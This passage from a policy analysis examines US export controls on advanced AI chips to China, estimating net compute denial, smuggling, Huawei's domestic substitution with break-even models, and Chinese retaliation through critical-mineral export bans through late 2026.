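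The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments every month. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's formal repeal of the diffusion framework as a major development in itself. Washington has replaced a worldwide system with one that covers particular countries and customers.

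BIS will consider applications to rent computing power to Chinese customers case by case, as it does applications to sell them H200s. If American customers receive 100,000 H200s, the January rule could allow 50,000 to go to China, with about 66 times the computing power that triggers the new requirement at a data centre. If the government approved sales on that scale, tight limits on renting would deny China little computing power.

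The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says that its 2023 wording already covered data centres where a restricted company used more than half the computing power. If BIS is right, some companies broke the law for years while relying on a reasonable reading of its guidance. The risk of penalties for past deals may deter data centres even if they doubt that a court would agree with BIS.

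BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that government departments were split. This could change the rule's effect, because BIS will decide on the licences and may be less committed to the rule than the officials who wrote it. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight by Congress, which could make generous licensing harder to defend.

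### Calculating net denial

Net denial is the compute that China would have had without the controls, minus the compute it has with them:

Net denial = *D* − (*L* + *R* + *S* + *H*)

*D* is the compute Chinese developers would have had without the controls, *L* is what they buy legally from abroad, *R* is what they rent abroad, *S* is what they obtain through diversion and *H* is what domestic chipmakers supply. All five should refer to the same date and measure computing power rather than the number of chips, since an H20 has much less computing power than an H200. Each chip should count only once, so a chip that a Chinese company owns in Malaysia, for example, can't count as both a purchase and a rental.

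Nobody can observe *D*, but past sales give a rough starting point. In late 2023 Nvidia said that 20 to 25 percent of its data centre revenue had come from selling products newly subject to licensing to China and other affected countries. If China accounted for all of those sales and American companies had bought everything else, China would have received 25 to 33 units of compute for every 100 in America. Both assumptions are too simple, and the first controls were already in force. American companies have also greatly increased their spending since then, and Chinese companies might not have kept pace even without controls. The example below uses 30.

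The earlier estimates of America's compute advantage, sixteen to one and ten to one, imply that China now has 6 or 10 units of compute. Estimates like these may leave out rented chips. If Chinese developers rent a third of the compute they use and the sixteen-to-one figure omits it, the real ratio is about eleven to one. The example therefore uses 10 units.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects nearly a third of China's advanced compute to come from chips rented abroad by the end of 2027, and 7 percent from smuggled chips. Legal purchases and domestic chips would together supply the remaining 60 percent or so. The institute favours tighter controls on chip sales to China, so it has a reason to draw attention to ways around them, though its forecast may still be right.

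The table applies those shares to the 10 units and then changes one source at a time.

| | Legal purchases and domestic chips | Rented abroad | Diverted | Total | Net denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast shares | 6.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Renting ends | 6.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 23.3 |
| Diversion ends | 6.0 | 3.3 | 0 | 9.3 | 20.7 |
| H200 sales add 5 units | 11.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

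On these numbers, the controls deny China two thirds of the compute it would have had. Ending all renting raises net denial by about 3 units if Chinese companies replace none of the rented compute, and by less than 2 if they replace half. Ending diversion adds less than 1 unit. Selling more H200s could undo both gains. The cap would allow the extra 5 units if H200s made up a tenth of American compute, although Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases could keep sales well below the cap. A reported halt in shipments of Hopper chips, which include the H200, would also keep sales well below the cap while it lasted.

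These differences in compute change the lead by only a few months. Cutting China's compute from 10 units to 6.7, a factor of 1.5, lengthens the lead by two to four months at Alexander's conversion rate, or by about one month if a sixteenfold compute advantage gives a lead of only six and a half months. Raising China's compute from 10 units to 15 shortens the lead by the same amount.

The amount of compute denied depends heavily on *D*. If China would have had only 15 units without controls, perhaps because its companies could not have paid for more, the controls deny 5 units instead of 20. If it would have had 50, they deny 40. But the gain from ending renting is 3.3 units whatever *D* is, because *D* cancels out. A government deciding whether to tighten an existing control needs to know how much compute the leak supplies and what would replace it, and both are easier to estimate than *D*.

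### How much diversion there is

The 7 percent forecast for smuggling conflicts with other estimates. Alexander's estimate that smuggling cut America's advantage from 31-fold to tenfold implies that about 68 percent of China's new compute was smuggled. The figures may differ partly because his covers only compute added over a limited period, while the institute's covers all the advanced compute China will have at the end of 2027, including what it rents. Smuggling's share could also shrink as other sources grow.

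The difference affects which gap deserves attention. If 68 percent of the 10 units came from diversion, ending it would deny China 6.8 units, twice as much as ending the renting in the table. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to settle which gap deserves attention.

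Enforcement cases reveal only some of the smuggling, so they give only a minimum. In December 2025, American prosecutors said that one network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Assuming $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 4 percent of the central estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better policing, so it doesn't show by itself that a control is failing.

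The largest penalties can concern chipmaking equipment rather than AI chips. In February 2026, the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally exporting its machines, according to BIS. Such cases are relevant to *H* because the equipment can help China make chips for years, while a smuggled AI chip adds only its own computing power.

### Whether less compute has meant weaker models

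Alexander's conversion implies that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should produce a lead of 14 to 29 months, far more than most measurements show. The controls should be judged by comparing Chinese models with how good they would have been with more chips. A country six months behind with the controls might have been level without them, so the shorter measured lead doesn't prove that the controls don't work, though critics could reasonably take it as evidence.

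Copying American work could explain much of the difference. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would lag by 13 or 14 months if they had no American work to follow, which is close to the bottom of the 14-to-29-month range. The agreement may be a coincidence, since both figures rest on judgement. If it isn't, the controls slow Chinese developers, but access to American work makes up for much of the delay.

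Chinese developers can also put a larger share of their compute into training models and less into inference, which means running the finished models for users. Suppose American companies have 100 units of compute and use 10 for training, while Chinese companies have 6.25 and use 2.5. America's advantage is then four to one in training, but 90 to 3.75, or twenty-four to one, in everything else. A chip shortage could therefore leave the best Chinese model fairly close to the best American one while greatly limiting how many people can use it.

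The choice of which chips to restrict also affects training and inference differently. Training depends heavily on how fast a chip calculates. Inference, the process by which a model writes an answer, is often limited by memory speed, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new word or part of a word. The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but its memory is about a fifth faster. If each step requires reading 50 gigabytes, the H20 can manage at most 80 steps a second for one user and the H100 67, though calculation speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once. The October 2023 limits therefore stopped sales of the best training chips while allowing one that was very good at inference.

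The distinction between training and inference has become less clear. Many developers now improve a model by having it attempt large numbers of problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Generating those attempts is inference, though its purpose is training. Chips like the H20 can therefore help improve models as well as serve users, which strengthens the case for the December 2024 limits on memory.

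Zhipu's reported delays suggest that the shortage is real. But a delayed release could mean that a company couldn't finish training its model or that it couldn't serve enough customers. If training is the problem, the controls are holding back what Chinese AI can do, but if the problem is serving customers, the model already exists and the Chinese government could still run it for a few important purposes.

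Limits on inference compute matter much less for a task that one copy of a model can complete than for uses that need many copies, such as automating office work, searching large amounts of software for weaknesses or running thousands of AI researchers at once. The same net denial of compute therefore helps an American government more if it mainly fears mass automation of China's military and research than if it fears a single dangerous model.

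## Substitution by the restricted country

The main long-run objection to chip controls is that they speed up the growth of *H*, the compute that the restricted country's own chipmakers supply. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, and Huawei spends the money on developing better chips. The United States would then have an advantage for a few years, but afterward China would have more compute than it would have had under free trade and would no longer need American suppliers.

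### A break-even example

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, 20 from domestic chips and 80 from imports. Without controls, both double every year. Controls cut imports by three quarters, to 20 units, which still double every year. But domestic supply now triples every year, because local chipmakers have more customers and more state support. The last column shows a weaker response, in which domestic supply grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

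| Years after the controls | No controls | Controls, domestic supply triples | Controls, domestic supply grows 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 400 | 260 | 205 |
| 3 | 800 | 700 | 473 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,940 | 1,101 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 5,500 | 2,593 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 15,860 | 6,163 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 46,300 | 14,767 |

The restricted country overtakes the path it would have followed without controls once its domestic chips make up for the missing imports. If domestic production triples each year, that happens when 20 × 3^*t* = 80 × 2^*t*, or 1.5^*t* = 4, which gives about 3.4 years. If production grows 2.5 times a year, the condition becomes 1.25^*t* = 4, and it takes about 6.2 years. Nobody can forecast Chinese chip production well enough to distinguish these two growth rates, yet the difference between them moves the break-even date by almost three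 years.

Whether the controls succeed depends on when compute matters most. If the decisive period is year 2, the controls leave the rival with 260 units instead of 400 if its domestic supply triples each year, or 205 if it grows 2.5-fold. If the decisive period is year 5, the controls still work with 2.5-fold growth, leaving the rival with 2,593 units instead of 3,200, but they backfire badly if domestic supply triples each year. Two people who agree on every fact about Chinese chips could therefore disagree about the controls because one expects superintelligence in 2028 and the other in 2040.

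The faster growth also has to last. If domestic supply triples each year for three years and then goes back to doubling, the controlled country's total supply stays at 87.5 percent of what it would have been without controls. Catching up also takes longer if the domestic industry starts smaller. If only 5 of the original 100 units were domestic, tripling each year would take 6.7 years instead of 3.4 to make up for the lost imports.

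Adopting the controls and later lifting them can be worse for the United States than keeping them or never adopting them. If imports returned to their old path after three years, the rival would have 540 domestic units and 640 imported ones, for a total of 1,180 instead of 800. This assumes that its companies still want the imports and its government lets them in.

### How controls encourage substitutes

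Chip designers spend a lot before they sell anything. A $2 billion design adds $20,000 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 100,000, but $2,000 if it sells a million. Controls give Huawei customers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* says demand has reportedly raised the price of one Huawei chip, the Ascend 950PR, by about 20 percent. But the increase also suggests that Huawei now has more customers than it can supply, so more demand would do little for its output in the short run.

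Governments can encourage substitution with subsidies and purchasing rules. China now requires firms building chip factories to show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, and eventually wants 100 percent, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Such rules are easier to impose when foreign supplies might disappear anyway. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to move faster, Business Recorder reported. Huang had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but his account of how the controls affect Chinese industry is plausible.

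Software is hard to replace because most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, and moving to another chip means rewriting and debugging them. Once one company has done this, others can often reuse the result. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to its V4 model so that Huawei could prepare its chips. The state newspaper Global Times reports that free software for running V4-Pro now works on several Huawei systems. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years. Any improvements to the Chinese software would remain if the export controls ended.

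Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that better methods have eroded the advantage the controls created, and points to Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which ran on H20 chips that Nvidia could sell legally at the time. The best-known case is DeepSeek, whose V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each word or part of a word. This cuts the computation to about an eighteenth of what using all of them would take.

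It is unclear how much of this efficiency the controls caused. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says that scarcity "likely incentivized" many of China's openly shared innovations. But developers everywhere want to save compute, and Google researchers had published a version of V3's basic technique in 2017. Some of the apparent efficiency may also reflect circumvention of the controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese models suggesting they were trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips.

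Efficiency gains don't remove the need for chips either. If a Chinese developer halves the compute a model needs and keeps the method secret, the effect is the same as doubling the developer's chips. But DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and an American company that adopts them gets the same saving on a much larger stock of chips.

Another way to save compute is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If a model solves a difficult problem once in a thousand attempts, a developer working alone has to run about a thousand attempts to get one good solution to learn from, while a developer who can copy the solution from an American model needs only one answer. Chip controls therefore make distillation more attractive. But a company that relies on distillation depends on American models instead of American chips, and it loses the saving if American developers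 block the practice.

### What Chinese chipmakers can produce

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on paper. Huawei's 2026 output would have the processing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much compute. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, the share is only 6 percent.

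ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Huawei's production is small compared with Nvidia's, but a year of it would add almost a third to the central figure.

The main limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch's estimate of where Huawei gets its memory shows how much of this year's production is really substitution:

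| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory made in China |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory this year. Only 240,000 of the chips contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Installing 160,000 would take half of the 950DT chips that Epoch estimates will be produced in 2026.

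Manufacturing is the other limit. The Chinese foundry SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML, so it prints fine circuits by passing each wafer (the disc of silicon that holds the chips) through older machines several times. This is slower and produces more defects. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

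Huawei's 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while those in the newer 950 are only about 400. Huawei gave up some performance per chip, probably to get more working chips from each wafer, since smaller pieces are more likely to be free of defects. At a hypothetical average of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the chance that a piece has none is e^(−0.2 × area), or 26 percent for the larger size and 45 percent for the smaller. Chipmakers can often still use a defective piece by switching off the damaged part.

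SMIC's total capacity is a poor measure of how many AI chips it can make, because most of its lines can't make them and the lines that can also serve other customers. Global Times reports that total capacity rose from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the year to September. At a 45 percent yield, making 1.5 million units of the 950 chip would take less than 1 percent of that capacity.

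Huawei's claims are more optimistic than these estimates, but they conflict less than the headlines suggest. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. That could easily be true, since the American and Chinese governments have both restricted Nvidia's sales. Xu also says Huawei can't meet demand even in China and has no plans for a full expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei's next flagship chip, the 960DT, will arrive in early 2027, several months ahead of schedule. Based on its published specifications, it will roughly match Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

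Huawei tries to compensate by linking many chips together, eventually up to 100,000 in a cluster. This uses more electricity, but China has plenty. Huawei's chips also compare better with Nvidia's when memory bandwidth matters more than calculation speed. If a Huawei 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as an Nvidia B300 at $40,000. Chinese chips may therefore replace Nvidia's for serving users well before they do for training. Similarly, an industry expert quoted in Global Times in November thought China could keep pace in affordable, practical AI, but that the gap between the best models could last "for quite some time".

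In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, supposes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than most analysts think possible. He finds that even then, Huawei's output would shrink relative to Nvidia's, from about 5 percent in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If so, the break-even date isn't getting closer, because reaching it requires domestic supply to grow faster than the imports it replaces would have grown.

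Epoch's figures allow for more catching up later. It expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory rises from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, these figures give Nvidia a total compute advantage of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028 over Huawei chips with only Chinese memory. Measured in compute, Huawei's output of these chips would therefore rise from about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output to 1 percent. If that share kept doubling every two years, and China would otherwise have bought a fifth of Nvidia's output, Huawei would need until about 2037 to replace the lost purchases. Other Chinese chipmakers or a breakthrough in lithography could make this happen sooner.

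### Whether selling chips preserves dependence

If controls speed up substitution, sales might slow it down. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that Chinese companies that can buy good American chips will keep writing software for them, leaving Huawei with fewer customers and less money for research. America could also cut off supplies later, when doing so might matter more.

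President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales was close to a test of the theory, and Beijing didn't respond as predicted. In early January 2026, officials reportedly told some technology companies to stop ordering the chip and were considering requiring H200 buyers to buy a certain share of Chinese chips too. A week later they reportedly said they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university laboratories. The companies themselves wanted the chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance were each reportedly ready to order more than 200,000.

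Beijing later relaxed its position slightly. According to The Information, it planned to let some of the biggest AI companies buy small numbers of H200s because of a shortage. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, several large internet companies had received around 10,000 H200s each, but about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Those 600,000 chips have about two thirds as much processing power as all the chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

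On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and gave no reason. The halt came a day after the remote-access rule and a week after Huang lost his job, so it isn't clear evidence about Beijing's policy. But a Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said China had largely been refusing deliveries before then.

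Supporters of controls can reasonably conclude that selling American chips to China doesn't keep it dependent on them, because Beijing will admit only as many as it can without doing unacceptable harm to its own chipmakers. This rationing may be the worst result for Washington. In the invented example, if the rival's own government keeps out half of the imports and domestic supply still triples, the rival overtakes its unrestricted path after 2.7 years instead of 3.4. It does so sooner because it has more foreign chips in the meantime and its chipmakers lose nothing.

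Critics of controls can read the same events as proof that the H200 arrived too late to undo the damage the controls had done. On this reading, earlier sales might have kept Chinese companies dependent on American chips. By the time the H200 was available, Washington's reversals over the weaker H20 in 2025 had given Beijing good reason to think it might lose access to the H200 too. Xu argues that Huawei's chips are slower but that customers can count on getting them.

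In December 2025, McGuire wrote that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly" a tactic to obtain better chips. But Beijing then kept out most H200s too, which counts against his view unless Beijing was waiting for Blackwell chips. A policy of protecting Huawei explains both refusals more simply, and also fits the fact that Beijing approved small quantities during a shortage.

The test began after years of restrictions, so it can't settle the larger question of what would have happened if Washington had never denied the chips. Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if Washington might stop the sales, and that possibility is why Beijing wants its own chips. Sales are more likely to preserve dependence if the seller can credibly promise not to exploit it, but that promise would remove much of the dependence's strategic value.

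The commercial argument for selling chips to China is that losing those sales would leave American companies less to spend on research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025, ITIF) estimates that they would lose about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China, a much broader scenario than a ban on advanced AI chips. In the same model, mainland Chinese firms gain only $9 billion, less than their competitors in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan or Japan. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports a study that found no effect of the recent controls on innovation.

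### How much the controls caused

China wanted its own chip industry long before the American export controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published Made in China 2025, a plan for self-sufficiency in advanced industries, a year later. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* dates the decisive moment to April 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. The 2022 controls therefore can't fairly be blamed for all the substitution since then. But the ZTE cutoff was itself an American export control, so it doesn't show that China would have moved as fast without any American restrictions.

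The controls look more effective if some of the growth in domestic supply is credited to Chinese policy. Suppose domestic supply would have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year without controls, and controls raise that to a factor of three. The rival then overtakes the path it would have followed without controls after 4.2 years rather than 3.4. If domestic supply would have tripled each year anyway, the only effect of the controls is that the rival loses its imports, so it never overtakes that path.

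The best evidence that controls can cause innovation comes from the 2007 US restrictions on exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The US government had planned to control 77 categories of product but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule. Research spending rose by 49 percent and patent applications by 41 percent at the affected firms relative to the others. At Chinese suppliers of the controlled products, related patent applications more than quadrupled.

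This comparison is much better than looking only at the growth of Chinese research, since research was growing throughout China. But the government dropped the 18 categories partly because they mattered less to the military, so the two groups of products already differed. The researchers also found that imports of controlled goods from all countries fell by 55 percent. The firms were trying hard to adapt, but patents don't show whether their products ended up equally good.

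Studies of the Entity List, which requires licences for exports to named organisations, disagree. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 percent, or 14 percent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms with the most patents were affected less, which suggests that listing would hold Huawei back less than it would a weaker company.

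Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found the opposite. Among companies on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022, patents and research spending rose after a company was added to the Entity List. Their sample covers only publicly traded companies and a shorter period, when Beijing was already pushing for self-reliance. Another study, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that research intensity rose by 16.58 percent in the year after a company was added. If intensity means research spending as a share of revenue, a fall of about 14 percent in revenue would produce the same rise without any increase in research spending. This is plausible because Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that being added to the list significantly reduces firms' revenue.

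The studies agree more about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to listed firms' fields, even though they fell at the listed firms themselves. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Chinese suppliers' shares gained 3.48 percent more than expected after American sanctions on their customers, while American suppliers' shares lost 2.93 percent. Huawei is therefore the company most likely to benefit when Alibaba can't buy Nvidia's chips, and CXMT is the most likely to benefit when Huawei can't buy foreign memory.

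AI chips differ from most of the products in these studies because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that China would use to make substitutes. The chip controls send customers to Huawei, while the equipment controls limit how many chips its partners can make. Extra research can then raise patent counts for years without raising production much. If Washington kept the ban on chips but let the restrictions on equipment and memory weaken, Chinese chipmakers would still have guaranteed customers but would no longer face the main obstacle to supplying them.

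## Retaliation by rivals and hedging by allies

A Chinese company that buys Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's gets chips it can use even if Washington never changes its policy. Retaliation is meant to change that policy. If China stops selling a metal to the United States, Chinese producers lose customers, and the loss makes sense only if it leads Washington to drop a measure or hesitate over the next one.

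One way to distinguish retaliation from measures with a longer-term purpose is to see what happens when relations improve. Beijing paused a ban on selling certain metals to America after the two governments reached a truce. But a truce gives it little reason to drop its rule that new chip factories buy half their equipment at home, which helps Chinese suppliers regardless of American policy. Some measures serve both purposes, such as an export licence requirement that can punish one country today and be useful against another later.

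### When a threat is credible

A threat is credible if the state making it would still want to carry it out after the other side ignored it. Suppose an American chip control does China 10 points of harm, and a Chinese ban on mineral exports would have a 30 percent chance of making Washington withdraw the control. The ban's expected benefit to Beijing is 3 points. If the ban would do Beijing 2 points of harm through lost sales and damaged relations, Beijing should impose it, and Washington should believe the threat. If the harm would be 4 points, Beijing does better by backing down. It might impose the ban anyway to protect its reputation, since giving way once could invite more American controls.

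A credible threat can still fail to deter. If the control is worth 5 points to Washington and the ban would do 8 points of harm, Washington should give up the control only if doing so would lower the chance of a ban by more than 62.5 percentage points (5 ÷ 8).

Each use of this kind of leverage also gives customers another reason to pay for alternatives. Suppose American manufacturers spend $100 million a year on a Chinese metal. A supplier elsewhere would charge $115 million, and a year without the metal would cost them $300 million. Paying the extra $15 million is worthwhile once they think the chance of a cutoff is above 5 percent a year. They might have put it at 1 percent before China cut anyone off, but they would put it much higher afterwards. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China keeps its leverage for a while. Beijing reasons in the same way about American chips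 when it protects Huawei.

How quickly customers can switch suppliers depends on the material. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, but only 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*.

### The dispute over critical minerals

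In August 2023, ten months after the first American chip controls, China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which are used in semiconductors and fibre-optic cables. In September 2024, it extended the requirement to antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants.

China went further on 3 December 2024, one day after the Biden administration announced new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) bans exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. Under it, China will also in principle refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and will check graphite exports more strictly. The original Chinese text, *关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告* (2024), also threatens legal action against anyone, in any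 country, who passes the Chinese goods on to Americans in breach of these rules. American chip controls follow products across borders in much the same way.

In April 2025, during a fight over President Trump's tariffs, China put export controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. Given that timing, the move was not simply a response to chip controls. Beijing added wider restrictions in October, before Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month.

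China then suspended the October restrictions and the second clause of the 2024 notice. The United States suspended for a year its September 2025 rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. This is the clearest case of Chinese retaliation changing an American export control, although tariffs and farm purchases were also part of the deal.

| Chinese restriction | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
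|---|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | In force throughout the truce |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Controls on seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth restrictions | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

Reports give different dates for the end of the suspended metals ban, partly because the truce has more than one deadline. The general truce originally ran until 10 November 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended the wider rare-earth restrictions until the same November date, and Beijing later extended the suspension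 by two months.

China's Ministry of Commerce suspended the metals ban until 27 November 2026 in *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025). It then extended the suspension from 28 November to 27 January 2027 in a notice dated 23 November, which Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026) reproduces in full. The ban returns on 28 January unless Beijing renews the suspension again.

Exporters still need ordinary licences during the suspension. World Journal's *對美出口關鍵礦產禁令 中宣布延長暫停期* reports that Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the pause also leaves out heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets for weapons.

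### The threat of November 2026

On 17 November, the day after Washington announced its remote-access rule, China's Commerce Ministry said it would "take countermeasures" if the United States persisted. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry named neither a countermeasure nor a deadline, so it could later back down without obviously breaking its word.

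Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. Five days later, Beijing announced that it would keep the metals ban on hold.

Beijing renewed the suspension of its ban while the American rule remained in force. The suspension was about to expire, so Beijing could have brought back the ban by doing nothing. Its decision to renew is therefore more informative than the friendly statements in Shenzhen.

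The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted by NDTV before the renewal, thought Beijing should hold off on reimposing rare-earth controls because reimposing them would destroy the truce. She saw Trump as Xi's best hope of stopping further American export controls, which officials in other parts of the administration were pushing for. Trump had just helped Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, return as head of Nvidia on 23 November. Beijing may have expected the White House to soften the rule even if China did not retaliate.

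Beijing may instead be waiting to see how the US government handles the first licence applications before deciding whether to renew the suspensions. Both suspensions run out in January, before the February deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese customers to obtain licences. If so, Beijing could still carry out its threat, and a two-month renewal keeps up more pressure than a year-long one would.

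China did announce a new restriction on 30 November. From 29 December, exporters will need licences for some advanced legged robots and their parts. China accounted for 97 percent of humanoid robot shipments in the first three quarters of 2026. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* describes the move as a response to America's July restrictions on foreign robots, not to the chip rule. In Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), the Commerce Ministry instead says the robots have military uses and cites its duty to prevent proliferation. The two explanations are compatible, but neither makes the robot controls good evidence that Beijing has carried out its threat of 17 November.

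It may soon be impossible to tell which Chinese actions are a response to the chip rule. On 25 November Washington proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing again reserved the right to respond, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* reports that the tariff could reach 40 percent if talks fail and might take effect in February or March. If Beijing lets the metals ban return in January, either the tariffs or the chip rule could be the reason.

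The threat doesn't seem to have deterred Washington so far. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett has since said the government will tighten its controls further if it confirms that some of the most advanced chips reached China.

### Costs and benefits in different units

Before the ban, the US Geological Survey estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. The ban caused shortages, but some companies obtained the metals through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). Mineral controls leak just as chip controls do, so the actual loss was probably smaller than a complete cutoff would have caused.

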